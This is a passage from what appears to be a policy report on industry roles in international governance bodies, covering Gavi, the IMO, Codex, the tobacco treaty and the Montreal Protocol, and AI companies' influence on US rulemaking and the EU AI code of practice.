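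A later paper, Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like*, goes further by drafting treaty text. Its project would have a monopoly on developing AGI, with rules designed to keep the leading country from becoming a dictatorship. A small group of democracies would found the project, and the United States would have a permanent majority, with 52% of the votes. Whether the other members could restrain it would depend on which decisions needed more than a simple majority.

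On Intelsat's first governing committee, the American company Comsat voted for the United States, and the US government had no separate vote. This avoided counting a country twice, unlike the usual proposals for company seats, which would give companies votes alongside governments. But the US government had one obvious candidate, because Congress had created Comsat for the purpose, partly to prevent the telephone company AT&T from building a monopoly. Today it would have to choose among OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and others, and the chosen company would vote on a project that affected its competitors.

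Governments also had more bargaining power in 1964. The US government had paid for much of the early satellite research and controlled every American rocket. In AI, private companies own most of the advanced chips and employ most of the researchers, so they could ask for more than Comsat received. AGI would also matter more to armed forces than communications satellites did, and American export rules on military technology already made it hard for Intelsat to get some technical information in the 1960s and 1970s.

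Intelsat's main task was to build and run something its members wanted. Its record offers many lessons about sharing control of a joint project but very little evidence about whether a company would vote for rules that limited its own work.

### Vaccine makers on Gavi's board

Gavi, the Vaccine Alliance, pays for vaccines in poor countries. Because it is a foundation under Swiss law rather than an organisation of states, its founders could seat whomever they liked. The board has 18 members who represent institutions or groups, nine independent members, and a chief executive without a vote, according to Gavi (2026). Donor governments and the governments of countries that receive vaccines have five seats each. Manufacturers from industrialised countries have one seat and those from developing countries have another, so the industry has two of 27 votes. The other six representative seats belong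 to the World Health Organization (WHO), UNICEF, the World Bank, the Gates Foundation, civil society and research institutes.

Drug companies helped define the problem that Gavi exists to solve before they had a seat there. *The Private Sector and Gavi, the Vaccine Alliance* (Klabbers, 2025) recounts that at a World Bank summit in 1998, a representative of the companies asked why they should invest hundreds of millions of dollars in an AIDS vaccine when nobody was buying the existing vaccines for poor countries. The question provided valuable knowledge about how companies decide what to make. Gavi addressed the problem by combining the demand of many countries and guaranteeing that someone would pay.

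Conflicts of interest were rare at Gavi at first because a separate board controlled the money. Gavi merged the two boards in 2009, and companies that sold vaccines then sat on the board that decided which ones to pay for. The Dutch manufacturer Crucell joined the board in 2011. Nearly 60% of Crucell's revenue the year before had come from selling a single vaccine to Gavi, according to KFF's *Appointment of Drug Company to GAVI Board Draws Criticism From NGOs*.

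Oxfam and Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF) called on drug companies to leave the board of Gavi, the vaccine alliance, as Inter Press Service's *Corporate Influence Clouds Vaccine Pledging Conference* (2011) reported. Jon Pender of the drug company GSK replied that anyone without a potential conflict of interest "probably should not be at the table" (Fierce Pharma's *GAVI board hit with conflict of interest woes*). He had a point, since UNICEF and the recipient countries also gain or lose from the board's decisions. But the MSF Access Campaign argued that Gavi could work closely with the industry without giving it a vote, and Pender did not explain in that reply why the companies needed one.

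Gavi tried several remedies. That same year it sent the manufacturers' delegations out of the room while the board discussed whether to fund vaccines against more diseases. The companies thought this was too harsh, because they could have told the board how long production would take. In later years the board let them stay, make a statement and answer questions, but not vote. It now applies this rule to any organisation that could receive money as a result of a decision, and records in the minutes who did not vote.

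Vaccine manufacturers also held one of the 12 seats on Gavi's executive committee, which took urgent decisions between board meetings. They gave up the seat in 2012, according to the Center for Vaccine Ethics and Policy's *GAVI “strengthens governance structure”* (2012). A separate committee now takes commercially sensitive decisions, under Gavi's *Market-Sensitive Decisions Committee Charter* (2023). The board appointed 14 people to this committee from January 2026, and none of them represents a manufacturer, according to Gavi's minutes (2025).

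Gavi's *Conflicts of Interest Policy for Governance Bodies* (2020) requires members to declare their interests when they join, every year, and whenever a new one arises. The policy covers close relatives' interests, and apparent conflicts as well as actual ones. A board member who moves from one represented organisation to another is still treated as having an interest in the old one for 12 months. Members who seriously breach the policy can lose their seats.

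According to Gavi's *Declarations of Interest* (2026), two Pfizer executives hold the industrialised countries' industry seat and its alternate position, so one company represents many. The alternate also sits on Gavi's 13-member Governance Committee. Under the *Governance Committee Charter*, the committee monitors how Gavi applies its conflict-of-interest policy and must approve changes to the procedures. One member in 13 cannot decide much, but this committee is an odd place for a supplier.

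A seat also gives its holder early information, even without a vote. The developing-country manufacturers' network, DCVMN, passes Gavi's board papers on to all its member companies unless the papers are confidential (DCVMN, 2021). This is fairer than letting one company keep the papers to itself.

The Gates Foundation, which had committed $4.1 billion to Gavi by mid-2022, has a permanent seat on Gavi's board. The Klabbers chapter argues that this seat makes the foundation's views visible to the other members, who can then disagree with them. A large gift to the WHO, where the foundation has no seat, may instead bypass the governments that run the organisation. The same argument would apply to AI companies only if they stopped lobbying in private.

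### Whether the seats kept vaccine prices high

The most serious charge against the manufacturers was that Gavi paid them too much. The main example is the pneumococcal vaccine, which protects children against a common cause of pneumonia. In 2009 five governments and the Gates Foundation committed $1.5 billion to a scheme for the vaccine, which MSF's Daniel Berman called "corporate welfare". Manufacturers that joined agreed to charge no more than $3.50 a dose for ten years, and in return received an extra $3.50 on roughly the first 20% of doses. A company that charged the maximum would therefore receive about $4.20 a dose on average.

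Only two companies, GSK and Pfizer, supplied the pneumococcal conjugate vaccine until 2019. Each charged $3.40 a dose in 2013, and by 2019 Pfizer's price had fallen only 15%, to $2.90, according to *Public Health Value of a Hypothetical Pneumococcal Conjugate Vaccine (PCV) Introduction*. *Development strategy and lessons learned for a 10-valent pneumococcal conjugate vaccine (PNEUMOSIL®)* reports that the vaccine accounted for about 43% of Gavi's vaccine spending from 2016 to 2020. The Serum Institute of India then offered its own version for $2.

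Other prices fell much faster. In 2012 two manufacturers cut the price of the rotavirus vaccine by two-thirds after UNICEF, which buys the vaccines, paid for part of the supply in advance and promised to buy for five years. In 2013 an Indian company agreed to sell a vaccine against five diseases for $1.19, compared with an average of $2.17 the year before. The Gates Foundation had paid for technical help so the company could enter the market.

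Vaccine manufacturers held two seats on Gavi's board the whole time, so the seats cannot explain why one price barely moved while others fell sharply. The number of competitors and the way UNICEF and Gavi bought the vaccines explain the difference better. Owen Barder's reply to Oxfam and MSF for the Center for Global Development agreed with them that the prices Gavi paid should be published. Publishing prices would help a buyer regardless of who sat on its board.

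This does not fully clear the manufacturers, because Gavi's partners designed the pneumococcal scheme between 2006 and 2008, while the industry was on the board, and nobody knows what terms a board without it would have offered. Gavi's overall record is strong. It has helped vaccinate more than a billion children and prevent over 17.3 million deaths, according to MOPAN, a network of donor countries that assesses international organisations. Most of the credit surely belongs to the donors and the health workers who gave the injections, and how much the industry's seats contributed is unknown.

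Gavi's rule on voting would be hard to apply to AI. Many of Gavi's decisions concern one vaccine or one country's programme, and most of the board has no money at stake. Most rules on frontier models would affect every developer, so developers that followed Gavi's rule would in effect have no vote. Gavi and its suppliers also share the aim of vaccinating more children, whereas an AI regulator may want a developer to sell less, or later.

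### Seat, voting rule or missing counterweight

| Organisation | What business could decide | Main trouble | Likeliest source |
|---|---|---|---|
| ILO | A quarter of the votes on conventions | Employers stalled the review of strike cases | A committee that needed both groups' agreement |
| ITU | Technical standards, by consensus with states | Surveillance companies drafted standards for their own market | Too few opponents at the meetings |
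| Intelsat | Investment and operations, with votes by share | One country's operator dominated | The voting rule, and Comsat's second role as manager |
| Gavi | Two of 27 votes, none on a company's own funding | Suppliers sat on their customer's board | The seat itself |

Gavi was the only organisation where the seat alone created the problem, and a limit on voting removed much of it. A company with few votes can still do harm in a body that works by consensus, as the employers did at the ILO. Counting the votes in a new AI body, or calculating how many it takes to block a decision, would therefore miss part of the danger. The founders would also have to settle who chooses the cases and what happens if the members cannot agree.

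The organisations took very different amounts of time to correct themselves. Gavi took about three years after it merged its boards, and its suppliers had good reason to cooperate with such a large customer. Intelsat, whose founding agreement required renegotiation, took nine years. At the ILO, 14 years passed between the breakdown and the Court's opinion, although the constitution had allowed a referral to the Court from the start. AI developers do not depend on a regulator for their income, so an AI governance body would probably correct itself more slowly than Gavi did.

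These four cases cannot show what would have happened without business. There is no version of the ILO in which only governments vote to compare it with, so its successes may owe little to the employers. All four organisations also lasted for decades, and attempts that collapsed early would have left fewer records. The cases come from industries that many people outside the companies understood, and none of the four organisations had to regulate three or four companies that held most of the knowledge about a technology still in development.

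Gavi bought from its business members, Intelsat ran a network with them, and the ITU helped their products work together. None of the three existed to restrain those members. The ILO does write rules that cost employers money, but it examines governments and leaves them to deal with the companies. None of the four organisations has sent inspectors into a member company to decide whether it may release a product, which many people want an AI body to do.

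## What happened where business was limited to advice or shut out

Governments that think giving companies a vote is too risky could give them access without membership, as most international organisations do. *States as Gatekeepers in Global Governance* cites an estimate that 56% of international organisations offered private groups some access in 1990, and that more than 90% did two decades later. Some of these groups attend as observers or pay for programmes. Others send employees to join member states' delegations, where a company can influence a country's vote.

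### Company staff in state delegations at the IMO

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency that regulates shipping, gives votes only to its roughly 175 member states, and it prefers consensus to voting. Trade associations, unions and environmental groups can obtain "consultative" status, which in practice makes them observers who can read confidential papers, submit their own and speak. Transparency International's *IMO Governance Report* (2018) found that at the latest meetings of the IMO's five committees, trade associations outnumbered civil society groups 312 to 64 and labour organisations 312 to 101.

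Those figures leave out company staff who attend as part of a country's delegation. The IMO does not regulate whom governments appoint. InfluenceMap's *Corporate Capture of the IMO* (2017) reported that business interests partly represented 31% of the states at a recent meeting of the environmental committee. Transparency International reported that eight of the Marshall Islands' 12 delegates at the committee's July 2017 meeting worked for the private company that runs the country's ship registry.

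In *Influence and transparency at the IMO*, Psaraftis and Kontovas examined the attendance list for the committee's April 2018 meeting, which adopted the IMO's first climate strategy. The table shows some of the industry staff they found in state delegations. The true shares may be higher, because the list did not always give a delegate's real employer.

| Delegation | Delegates | Industry staff identified | Share |
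|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 45 | 7 from the shipowners' association | 16% |
| Brazil | 21 | 5 from the mining company Vale | 24% |
| Denmark | 24 | 4 from the shipping company Maersk, 2 from a trade association | 25% |
| Greece | 10 | 4 from the shipowners' union | 40% |

A company can also spread its staff over several delegations. DNV GL, which checks ships' safety for governments and sells services to shipowners, had four people with Germany, four with Norway and two with its own trade association. States may let such advisers speak for them, so one company could be heard three times in a debate, rather than once as it would have been under a rule that gave each company one seat.

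### Whether the presence amounted to capture

InfluenceMap concluded that the industry had captured the IMO and was delaying climate rules. It scored companies and trade associations on their websites, social media and chief executives' statements, and deducted points from those that opposed stricter efficiency standards or the EU's emissions trading scheme. Psaraftis and Kontovas call this scoring simplistic, because a shipowner may oppose a measure on grounds of safety or feasibility. The Loadstar reported that the World Shipping Council, one of the accused associations, said the study "seriously misrepresents" its approach. InfluenceMap also took part in the politics it was studying, attending the April 2018 meeting with a group of 29 environmental campaigners and researchers, the largest observer delegation that Psaraftis and Kontovas list.

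Transparency International instead rated the IMO on nine indicators of transparency, accountability and integrity, based on documents, informal talks with more than 20 people and a questionnaire that the IMO answered. The assessment is good evidence that the rules left the IMO open to influence. For example, delegates did not have to declare conflicts of interest. But an assessment of rules cannot show that companies changed a decision.

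Psaraftis and Kontovas agreed that the rules were too lax but found no evidence of a coordinated attempt to slow climate action. They put more of the blame on a dispute between rich and developing countries over who should bear the cost. Their judgement rests largely on their own experience of the meetings, and they admit that intent is very hard to prove. Prehn (2025) offers another explanation in *Breaking Through*. He took part in IMO talks for years while working for a Danish trade association, and he concludes that the most influential person in a controversial negotiation is the committee's chair, who chooses which options to present and when to call for a decision. His background might lead him to play down his own side's influence, but if he is right, the choice of chairs in an AI body would matter as much as the list of members.

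The IMO has since become more open, though not about who sits in delegations. In July 2024 its Council decided to live-stream its plenary meetings and publish its documents, according to the IMO. Lloyd's List's *IMO loosens media rules in transparency push* reported that journalists, who once needed speakers' consent to name them, may now quote delegations. In 2018, a group of governments that included the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and Panama resisted an attempt to examine the role of industry bodies.

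Company staff still attended the shipping talks in 2023. Climate Home News' *Dozens of oil & industry lobbyists attended secretive shipping emissions talks* identified ten oil and gas lobbyists, more than 50 shipping employees and 44 climate campaigners at a closed meeting. Switzerland's only delegate was a vice-president of the shipping company MSC. Within two weeks, governments had nevertheless agreed to aim for net-zero emissions by around 2050, up from the 2018 strategy's aim of halving them. The lobbyists evidently did not stop governments from setting a stronger target. However, a target costs a shipowner nothing until a rule enforces it, so the later votes on a rule are a better test of their influence.

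### The votes on a carbon price for ships

In April 2025 the IMO approved a draft of that rule, the Net-Zero Framework, by 63 votes to 16. It would have made ships pay for emissions above set limits from 2028. When governments met in October to adopt it, Saudi Arabia moved to postpone the decision for a year, and the motion passed by 57 votes to 49, with 21 abstentions, according to S&P Global's *IMO member states delay green bunker talks by a year* (2025). The motion would have failed if four of the 57 had voted the other way.

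The United States probably changed more than four votes. A week before the October vote, three members of President Trump's cabinet said they were considering sanctions, higher port fees and a ban on ships entering American ports if the framework passed. China, India and Panama, which had supported the framework in April, voted to delay it, while Japan and Greece abstained. In a statement carried by India Shipping News' *Adoption of the IMO NZF delayed*, researchers at University College London took these changes as evidence that the threats had worked.

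Shipping companies were divided. Owners of more than 1,200 ships had warned in September that the framework would cost the sector $20 billion to $30 billion a year by 2030, according to Bloomberg Law's *Shippers Warn Net Zero Plan Could Cost Over $300 Billion by 2035* (2025). But the International Chamber of Shipping, whose members control over 80% of the world's merchant fleet, was disappointed by the delay. In 2017, InfluenceMap had accused the chamber of leading the opposition to climate rules.

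The Chamber's change of position looks like self-interest, too. A new ship lasts for decades, and an owner who does not know the future rules may order one that burns the wrong fuel. The Chamber also wants an IMO emissions price to replace regional ones, so that owners do not pay twice for the same emissions. AI developers make a similar argument when they ask for one set of rules instead of many.

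The environmental committee ended another session on 4 December 2026 without voting on the framework, according to *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty* (Gao, 2026). Governments will negotiate over a new text in April, and ships would not have to comply before 2030. The outline for that text is weaker, according to Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026). It lets companies that miss their targets invest in clean shipping projects, and they might profit from these investments, instead of paying into a fund. The idea came from a group of countries that includes Saudi Arabia and Iraq. The Chamber said again that it was disappointed not to have a final agreement.

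In this dispute governments did more than shipping companies to block the rule. Oil exporters have their own reasons to oppose a carbon price, and Saudi Arabia owns most of Saudi Aramco, so removing every company employee from its delegation would hardly change its vote. Having company employees in a delegation also doesn't settle a country's position. In 2023 Brazil, with Vale's lobbyists in its delegation, was the strongest opponent of a tax on ships' emissions, which would have made Vale's exports to China more expensive. By October 2025 Brazil supported the framework, so Vale clearly had no veto, though the reversal was smaller than it seems because the framework charges only for emissions above the limits.

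### Food companies at the Codex commission

The Codex Alimentarius Commission, which the UN's food agency and the WHO set up in the early 1960s, writes international food standards, such as limits on pesticide residues. Only governments vote. The standards are voluntary, but since 1995 a country that follows them has been largely safe from challenge at the World Trade Organization, which makes them valuable to exporters.

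The best-known count of industry delegates is in *Cracking the Codex* (1993), a report by the National Food Alliance, a British campaign group. Of the 2,578 people who took part in Codex meetings between 1989 and 1991, 662 (26%) represented industry and 26 (1%) represented public interest groups. Nestlé sent more than 30 people, more than most countries did. Nearly half of the American delegates worked for industry. These figures are more than 30 years old, and since then more consumer groups have joined as observers and a trust fund has helped poorer countries attend.

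Nobody seems to have measured how much these delegates changed the standards, but two votes were close enough that a small influence could have mattered. In 1995 the commission approved residue limits for growth hormones in beef by 33 votes to 29, and in 2012 it approved limits for ractopamine, a drug that makes pigs and cattle leaner, by 69 to 67. Meat with residues below the limits would then count as safe in trade disputes. The drugs' makers and American meat exporters wanted both standards. But the United States government would probably have supported its meat exporters even if it had sent only civil servants.

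Industry can also lose at Codex, though it can take many years. The United States long resisted international guidance on labelling genetically modified food, which much of its food industry opposed. Codex usually works by consensus, so a few governments held up the text for nearly two decades. The United States dropped its objection in 2011, and the commission adopted a text that lets countries require labels. Employers caused a similar delay at the International Labour Organization, where they have their own seats, but at Codex companies needed only a government that took their side.

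### Shutting out the tobacco industry

Tobacco companies had no seat at the WHO in the 1980s and 1990s, but they worked hard to influence it. A committee led by the Swiss health official Thomas Zeltner reconstructed their efforts from internal documents that came out in American lawsuits. Its report in 2000 described how companies paid supposedly independent experts, worked through front groups, and encouraged other UN agencies and developing countries to resist the WHO's tobacco work. This is some of the strongest evidence that denying companies membership does not stop them from trying to steer an organisation.

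The WHO's tobacco treaty took effect in 2005 and now has 183 parties. Article 5.3 requires governments to protect their health policies from the "commercial and other vested interests of the tobacco industry". Under guidelines from 2008, officials should meet the industry only when strictly necessary for regulation, and in public where possible. Governments should also refuse the industry's money and draft laws, and keep its employees out of their delegations to the treaty's conferences. The International Maritime Organization (IMO) has no such rule for shipping companies.

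The parties have applied the rule strictly at their own conferences. They refused observer status to Interpol, which had accepted €15 million from Philip Morris International to fight smuggling. They have also sent the public out of meetings because industry people were sitting in the gallery, which made it harder for anyone, including the industry, to watch delegates.

Reuters reported in 2017, based on internal company documents, that Philip Morris had lobbied for delegations to include more officials from ministries other than health, such as finance and trade, which tend to care more about jobs and tax revenue. A few dozen such officials attended the first conference in 2006, and more than 100 attended some later ones. Philip Morris said that its contacts with governments were proper. Its lobbying may not explain the whole increase, since later conferences dealt with taxes and smuggling,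 which those ministries handle. Even so, a ban on company employees did not cover officials who shared some of the company's aims.

Countries apply Article 5.3 unevenly at home. The Global Tobacco Industry Interference Index, which campaign groups compile from public information, scores governments on matters such as unnecessary meetings with the industry, gifts and jobs for former officials. The 2021 edition covered 80 countries and gave the worst scores to the Dominican Republic, Switzerland and Japan. The Dominican Republic and Switzerland have never joined the treaty. Among countries that have, the rule works worst where the state has a stake in the industry. Japan's government owns about a third of Japan Tobacco. China, whose state monopoly is the world's largest cigarette maker, has included officials of the monopoly's regulator in its delegation.

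It is also unclear how much the treaty itself reduced smoking. The share of adults who use tobacco has fallen from about a third in 2000 to about a fifth. But a 2019 study in the *BMJ* by Steven Hoffman and colleagues compared cigarette consumption before and after governments adopted the treaty and found no significant change in the global trend. Consumption fell faster in rich countries and rose in many poorer ones, perhaps because companies moved their marketing there. The treaty is therefore good evidence that governments can write strict rules without the industry, but weaker evidence that such rules are enough to reduce smoking.

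### Why tobacco is a poor model for AI

The 2008 guidelines start from a "fundamental and irreconcilable conflict" between the tobacco industry and public health. A health ministry has no use for cigarettes and wants people to buy fewer of them. It doesn't need a manufacturer's help to raise tobacco taxes, ban advertising or require warnings on packets, and independent doctors can study the harm without it.

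AI differs in all these respects. Many governments want more AI for their hospitals, armies and economies. Evaluators need access to a model, and sometimes the developer's help, to find out what it can do. Governments that promised to meet AI developers only when strictly necessary would still have good reasons to meet them often. The United States and China, which regard their developers as national assets, would be in Japan's position and would probably apply such a rule just as loosely.

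The case for banning company employees from delegations depends less on these differences, because a government can learn from a developer's engineers in a technical meeting and still send only its own officials to vote. But many poorer countries have few AI specialists of their own, and some might leave delegation seats empty if they could not fill them with company employees.

### The WHO's rules on other outside groups

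In 2016 the WHO adopted a Framework of Engagement with Non-State Actors (FENSA) for its dealings with companies, charities, foundations and universities. Developing countries pushed hardest for it, according to *States as Gatekeepers in Global Governance*. They worried about money as much as lobbying. By 2012 the Gates Foundation had become the WHO's second-largest contributor, after the United States, and it had chosen which projects nearly all of its gifts would fund.

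The WHO's framework sorts outside groups by whose interests they serve, so an association that depends on companies counts as business even if it is formally a non-profit. The WHO checks each group before working with it and publishes what it finds in a register. It refuses all dealings with the tobacco and arms industries. Other companies may give money or evidence, but the WHO may not spend a company's money on writing health standards. International business associations can attend and speak at its governing meetings but cannot vote.

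*Privatizing International Governance* (Durkee, 2022) calls FENSA a landmark and notes that many other UN bodies have no specific rules on working with business. FENSA still has a large gap, because it covers the WHO's own dealings with companies but not the delegates governments choose. A drug company that could not pay for a WHO guideline could still advise a government that votes on one. There is little evidence on whether FENSA has changed the WHO's decisions. More generally, the article says, it is easier to show that private groups are present than to measure what they achieve.

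### Industry experts under the Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol limited business to advice and worked very well. In 1987, governments agreed to halve the use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals that destroy the ozone layer and were then used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. They also set up expert panels to report on how quickly industry could replace CFCs. Many of the experts worked for companies that made or used the chemicals, but they served as individuals. They reported what was technically possible, and governments decided what to require.

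In 1989 the technology panel concluded that industrial countries could cut CFCs by at least 95% by 2000, almost twice the cut that governments had agreed to. The next year governments decided to end CFC production by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the date for rich countries to 1996. Edward Parson's history of the treaty, *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003), gives the panels much of the credit. Companies sent good engineers because the engineers came home with solutions to their employers' problems, and experts from different companies could challenge one another's claims.

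Fire-safety experts had thought that halons, gases used to put out fires, were almost impossible to replace. Their committee found that most of the gas escaped during tests, training and leaks rather than in fires, so users could cut emissions quickly by changing how they tested and by recycling what they had. Rich countries stopped making halons in 1994. In electronics, companies that used CFCs to clean circuit boards found that they could use water instead or skip the cleaning. These users were useful witnesses because they had no reason to protect the chemical makers' sales, as the economists Milgrom and Roberts would have expected.

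### Why the chemical companies changed sides

American CFC makers had fought regulation since the 1970s. DuPont, the largest, made about a quarter of the world's supply. In early March 1988 its chairman told three senators that the science did not yet justify dramatic cuts. Less than two weeks later, a panel of more than 100 scientists reported that the ozone layer was thinning over the northern hemisphere as well as Antarctica. Before the end of the month, DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs.

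DuPont also had commercial reasons. CFCs brought in only about 2% of its revenue and were a cheap commodity that many companies could make. The substitutes were harder to make and sold for several times as much, but nobody would buy them while CFCs were legal. DuPont also expected the United States to regulate CFCs whatever other countries did, and a treaty would bind its European competitors as well. It had supported some international limit since 1986 for much the same reasons. The treaty therefore cost DuPont little and offered it a new market. The Chemical Weapons Convention, similarly, banned a product that companies did not want to sell.

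This history also shows how industry advice can steer a successful treaty. Many users replaced CFCs with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which chemical companies could sell at a good price. HFCs do not harm the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases. Greenpeace had promoted a refrigerator cooled by cheap hydrocarbons since 1992. Manufacturers fairly objected that hydrocarbons can catch fire. Governments did not agree to phase down HFCs until 2016.

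Frontier developers have less reason than DuPont to change sides, because their models are their main business and they have no safer substitute to sell at a higher price. Their interests could still change if customers or insurers refused to accept untested models, because a developer with good safeguards would then gain from a rule that made its competitors match them. The example of the electronics companies also suggests that an AI panel should include large users of AI, such as banks and hospitals, which can report which safeguards work in practice without having a developer's sales to protect.

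### Separating membership from industry power

The CFC and shipping industries wanted different things, so comparing them doesn't show that advice works better when companies stay out of delegations. A better comparison is methyl bromide, a gas that kills pests in soil. Under the Montreal Protocol, governments agreed to ban it in rich countries by 2005, except for "critical" uses. An expert committee under the same panel advised on those uses, and only states voted. But strawberry and tomato growers had no substitute they liked as much, and American growers lobbied their government for exemptions. For 2005, the first year of the ban, the other parties let the United States use about 37% of its 1991 amount. Some Californian strawberry growers kept using the gas for another decade.

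Companies had the same formal role in both cases, so that role cannot explain why rich countries gave up CFCs early and methyl bromide late. The growers' stronger opposition probably explains much of the difference, although methyl bromide was also harder to replace in some soils.

To find the effect of membership, researchers would need cases in which an industry's role changes while its interests stay the same. They could look for these by following each state over time. Comparing states that bring company staff with states that do not would be misleading, because a country with a big shipping industry is more likely both to appoint shipping staff and to oppose costly rules. The table shows how following states over time would work, using invented figures for states that added company staff to their delegations between two votes on similar rules.

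| | Opposed the first rule | Opposed the second rule | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| States that added company staff | 40% | 60% | +20 points |
| Similar states that did not | 40% | 55% | +15 points |

The first row shows a 20-point rise in opposition with company staff present, but opposition rose by 15 points even without them, so the staff can account for at most five points. Even those five points might not be due to the staff if the governments had already decided to oppose the rule and invited the companies to help them argue.

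The 2008 tobacco guidelines may offer a way around that problem, because the instruction to keep industry employees out of delegations applied to all parties at once. Researchers could check whether countries that had brought such employees before 2008 moved their positions toward stricter rules afterwards, compared with similar countries that never had. If the positions barely moved, the companies' influence probably came through finance ministries, state ownership and lobbying at home, and a rule about who sits in an AI body would not limit that kind of influence.

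## How AI companies have behaved when invited to help make rules

AI companies have already helped to make rules for themselves. Since 2023 they have agreed pledges with the White House, advised on a European code of practice and sent engineers to standards committees. Their conduct there is more direct evidence than the record of shipowners or tobacco companies. It can help show how far they swayed the rules in their favour and whether they kept the ones they helped to write. Most studies of their influence establish only that companies had access to officials or asked for a change, and few can show that a text changed because a company asked.

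### Interviews and public comments in the United States

For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues held 17 interviews with policy experts in January and February 2024. The experts included congressional staff, academics and people from think tanks, but nobody who worked for a developer of general-purpose AI models. Each looked at a list of ways an industry can influence policy and said which mattered most in AI. No Western government was enforcing rules on general-purpose AI at the time, so the study is now mainly of historical interest.

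| Channel of influence | Interviews that named it, out of 17 |
|---|---|
| Setting the agenda | 15 |
| Advocacy, such as private meetings and dinners | 13 |
| Funding and shaping academic research | 10 |
| Withholding or selecting information | 9 |
| The prestige of company experts and executives | 7 |
| The media | 7 |
| Flooding officials with information | 1 |

Most of the experts did not think that companies had captured American AI policy. They worried more about weak rules than about rules that shut out competitors, a concern that came up in only three interviews. A former congressional staffer said that companies like to fight in the "technical weeds", where they can produce statistics that officials cannot match. The experts were a small group, recruited partly through personal referrals, and the counts reflect what they believed companies were attempting rather than what companies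 achieved.

Two years later, in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues found 249 instances of what they call capture mechanisms in 100 news articles, and urged the public to treat the problem as an emergency. Their list of 27 mechanisms is useful, but the total is hard to interpret because it includes alleged breaches of privacy and copyright law, which may be serious misconduct without influencing a rule. Journalists also favour stories about conflict. The paper says it does not measure the extent of capture.

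Public comments leave a better record, because American agencies must usually invite them before issuing a rule. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva et al., 2026) examined 2,664 substantial comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. Companies cited less evidence than any other kind of organisation. At equal length, comments from universities, civil society groups, government bodies and trade associations contained 1.7 to 2.4 times as many citations as company comments. Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as companies did. If companies overwhelmed regulators with technical evidence that nobody else could match, some of it should appear in these comments.

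Trade associations cited legal sources more than three times as often as individual companies did, so companies may leave some of the arguing to the associations that represent them. When companies cited their own research, 64% of it had not been peer-reviewed, compared with 39% for universities.

Tran and colleagues conclude that there is little support for the idea that companies capture regulators through public comments alone. This is a fair reading, but a company that can meet officials in private has less need to put its evidence in writing. Public comments may also have little effect on rules. Tran and colleagues cite a study of 854 federal rules in which, about two-thirds of the times agencies referred to comments, they did not change the binding text.

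### How the EU's code of practice changed

The EU's AI Act sets out only briefly what developers of general-purpose models must do, and a voluntary code of practice fills in the details. A developer that signs and follows the code can more easily show that it obeys the law. Thirteen independent experts began drafting the code in September 2024, with comments from about 1,000 participants, and the European Commission published the final text on 10 July 2025.

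Developers had better access to the drafters than other participants did. In April 2025, the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory and its German partner LobbyControl reported in *Coded for Privileged Access* that model developers attended separate workshops with the experts who chaired the drafting. Fifteen American companies made up nearly half of those invited. The other 350 or so organisations could not attend and, according to sources, never received the promised minutes. In the larger meetings, they had to submit questions beforehand through an app and could not unmute themselves. Civil society groups got their own workshop only after the third and last public draft.

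The companies saw the process differently. Google complained to the Commission in January 2025 that other participants heavily outnumbered model developers. Project DISCO, a blog run by a technology trade association, argued that the drafting had gone off track early on. The developers' special role also had a legal basis. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) points out that the AI Act gives them the leading part and others a supporting one. Separate technical meetings made sense because developers would have to carry out the measures, but it is harder to justify withholding the minutes from the other participants.

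The campaigners also objected to the consultants who helped the AI Office run the process. One of them, Wavestone, had won a Microsoft partner award at the end of 2024, while it was working on the code. Insiders said the consultants organised meetings and summarised written comments, which gave them some influence over what the drafters read but no say in the text. In June, the two groups planned to take the matter to the European Ombudswoman, according to Table.Media's *GPAI Code of Conduct* (2025).

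Campaigners obtained confidential papers that Google and Microsoft had submitted to EU member states. The companies argued in identical wording that "large-scale, illegal discrimination" should be an optional risk. They also objected that the copyright measures would make them prove their own compliance. The table compares the drafts, as Corporate Europe Observatory describes them, with the final text.

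| Subject | Second draft, December 2024 | Third draft, March 2025 | Final text, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large-scale illegal discrimination | A risk that developers of the most advanced models must assess | An optional risk | Not among the four risks they must always assess, though they must consider fundamental rights when looking for others |
| Training data obtained from other parties | Check it for copyright problems | Make "reasonable efforts" to obtain information about it | No such measure |
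| Output that infringes copyright | A ban on infringing uses | "Reasonable efforts" to reduce the risk | Technical safeguards against it, and a ban on infringing uses |

The final text gave companies most of what they wanted on discrimination, and more than the third draft had on other parties' data. But it is firmer than the third draft on infringing output, and it tells developers to exclude known piracy websites when they collect training data. It also kept the requirement for outside evaluation, although a participant told the campaigners that the industry had resisted it. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), signatories must have independent outsiders evaluate their models, at least if they can find qualified ones.

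The table comes closest to showing that companies changed the code, but a change that follows a company's request may have had other causes. Microsoft and Google argued that the draft went beyond the AI Act, and their argument had some merit on discrimination. The Act defines a systemic risk as one specific to the abilities of the most advanced models, but much simpler software can also discriminate. The drafters may have found this argument convincing.

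Politics may also have played a part. By early 2025 the Commission wanted to cut regulation, and President Trump had threatened tariffs over European rules on American technology companies. Euronews (2025) reported at the end of April that the US mission to the EU had also sent a letter opposing the code. The letter came too late to explain the third draft, but it could have affected the final text.

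The last stage is the hardest to judge because the drafters worked in private after the 30 March deadline for comments. In *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) wrote in June that the Commission had given a few leading American companies privileged access near the end of the process. Dawn reported that EU officials denied industry pressure had weakened the code. Outsiders cannot tell who is right without a record of the companies' conversations with the Commission.

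The companies' strongest leverage was probably that they could refuse to sign. One civil society representative told the campaigners that without the companies' signatures the code would be "a massive waste of resources", so the drafters had to offer the companies enough to get them to sign. An international body with voluntary membership would face the same pressure, whether or not companies had votes.

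### Who signed and who refused

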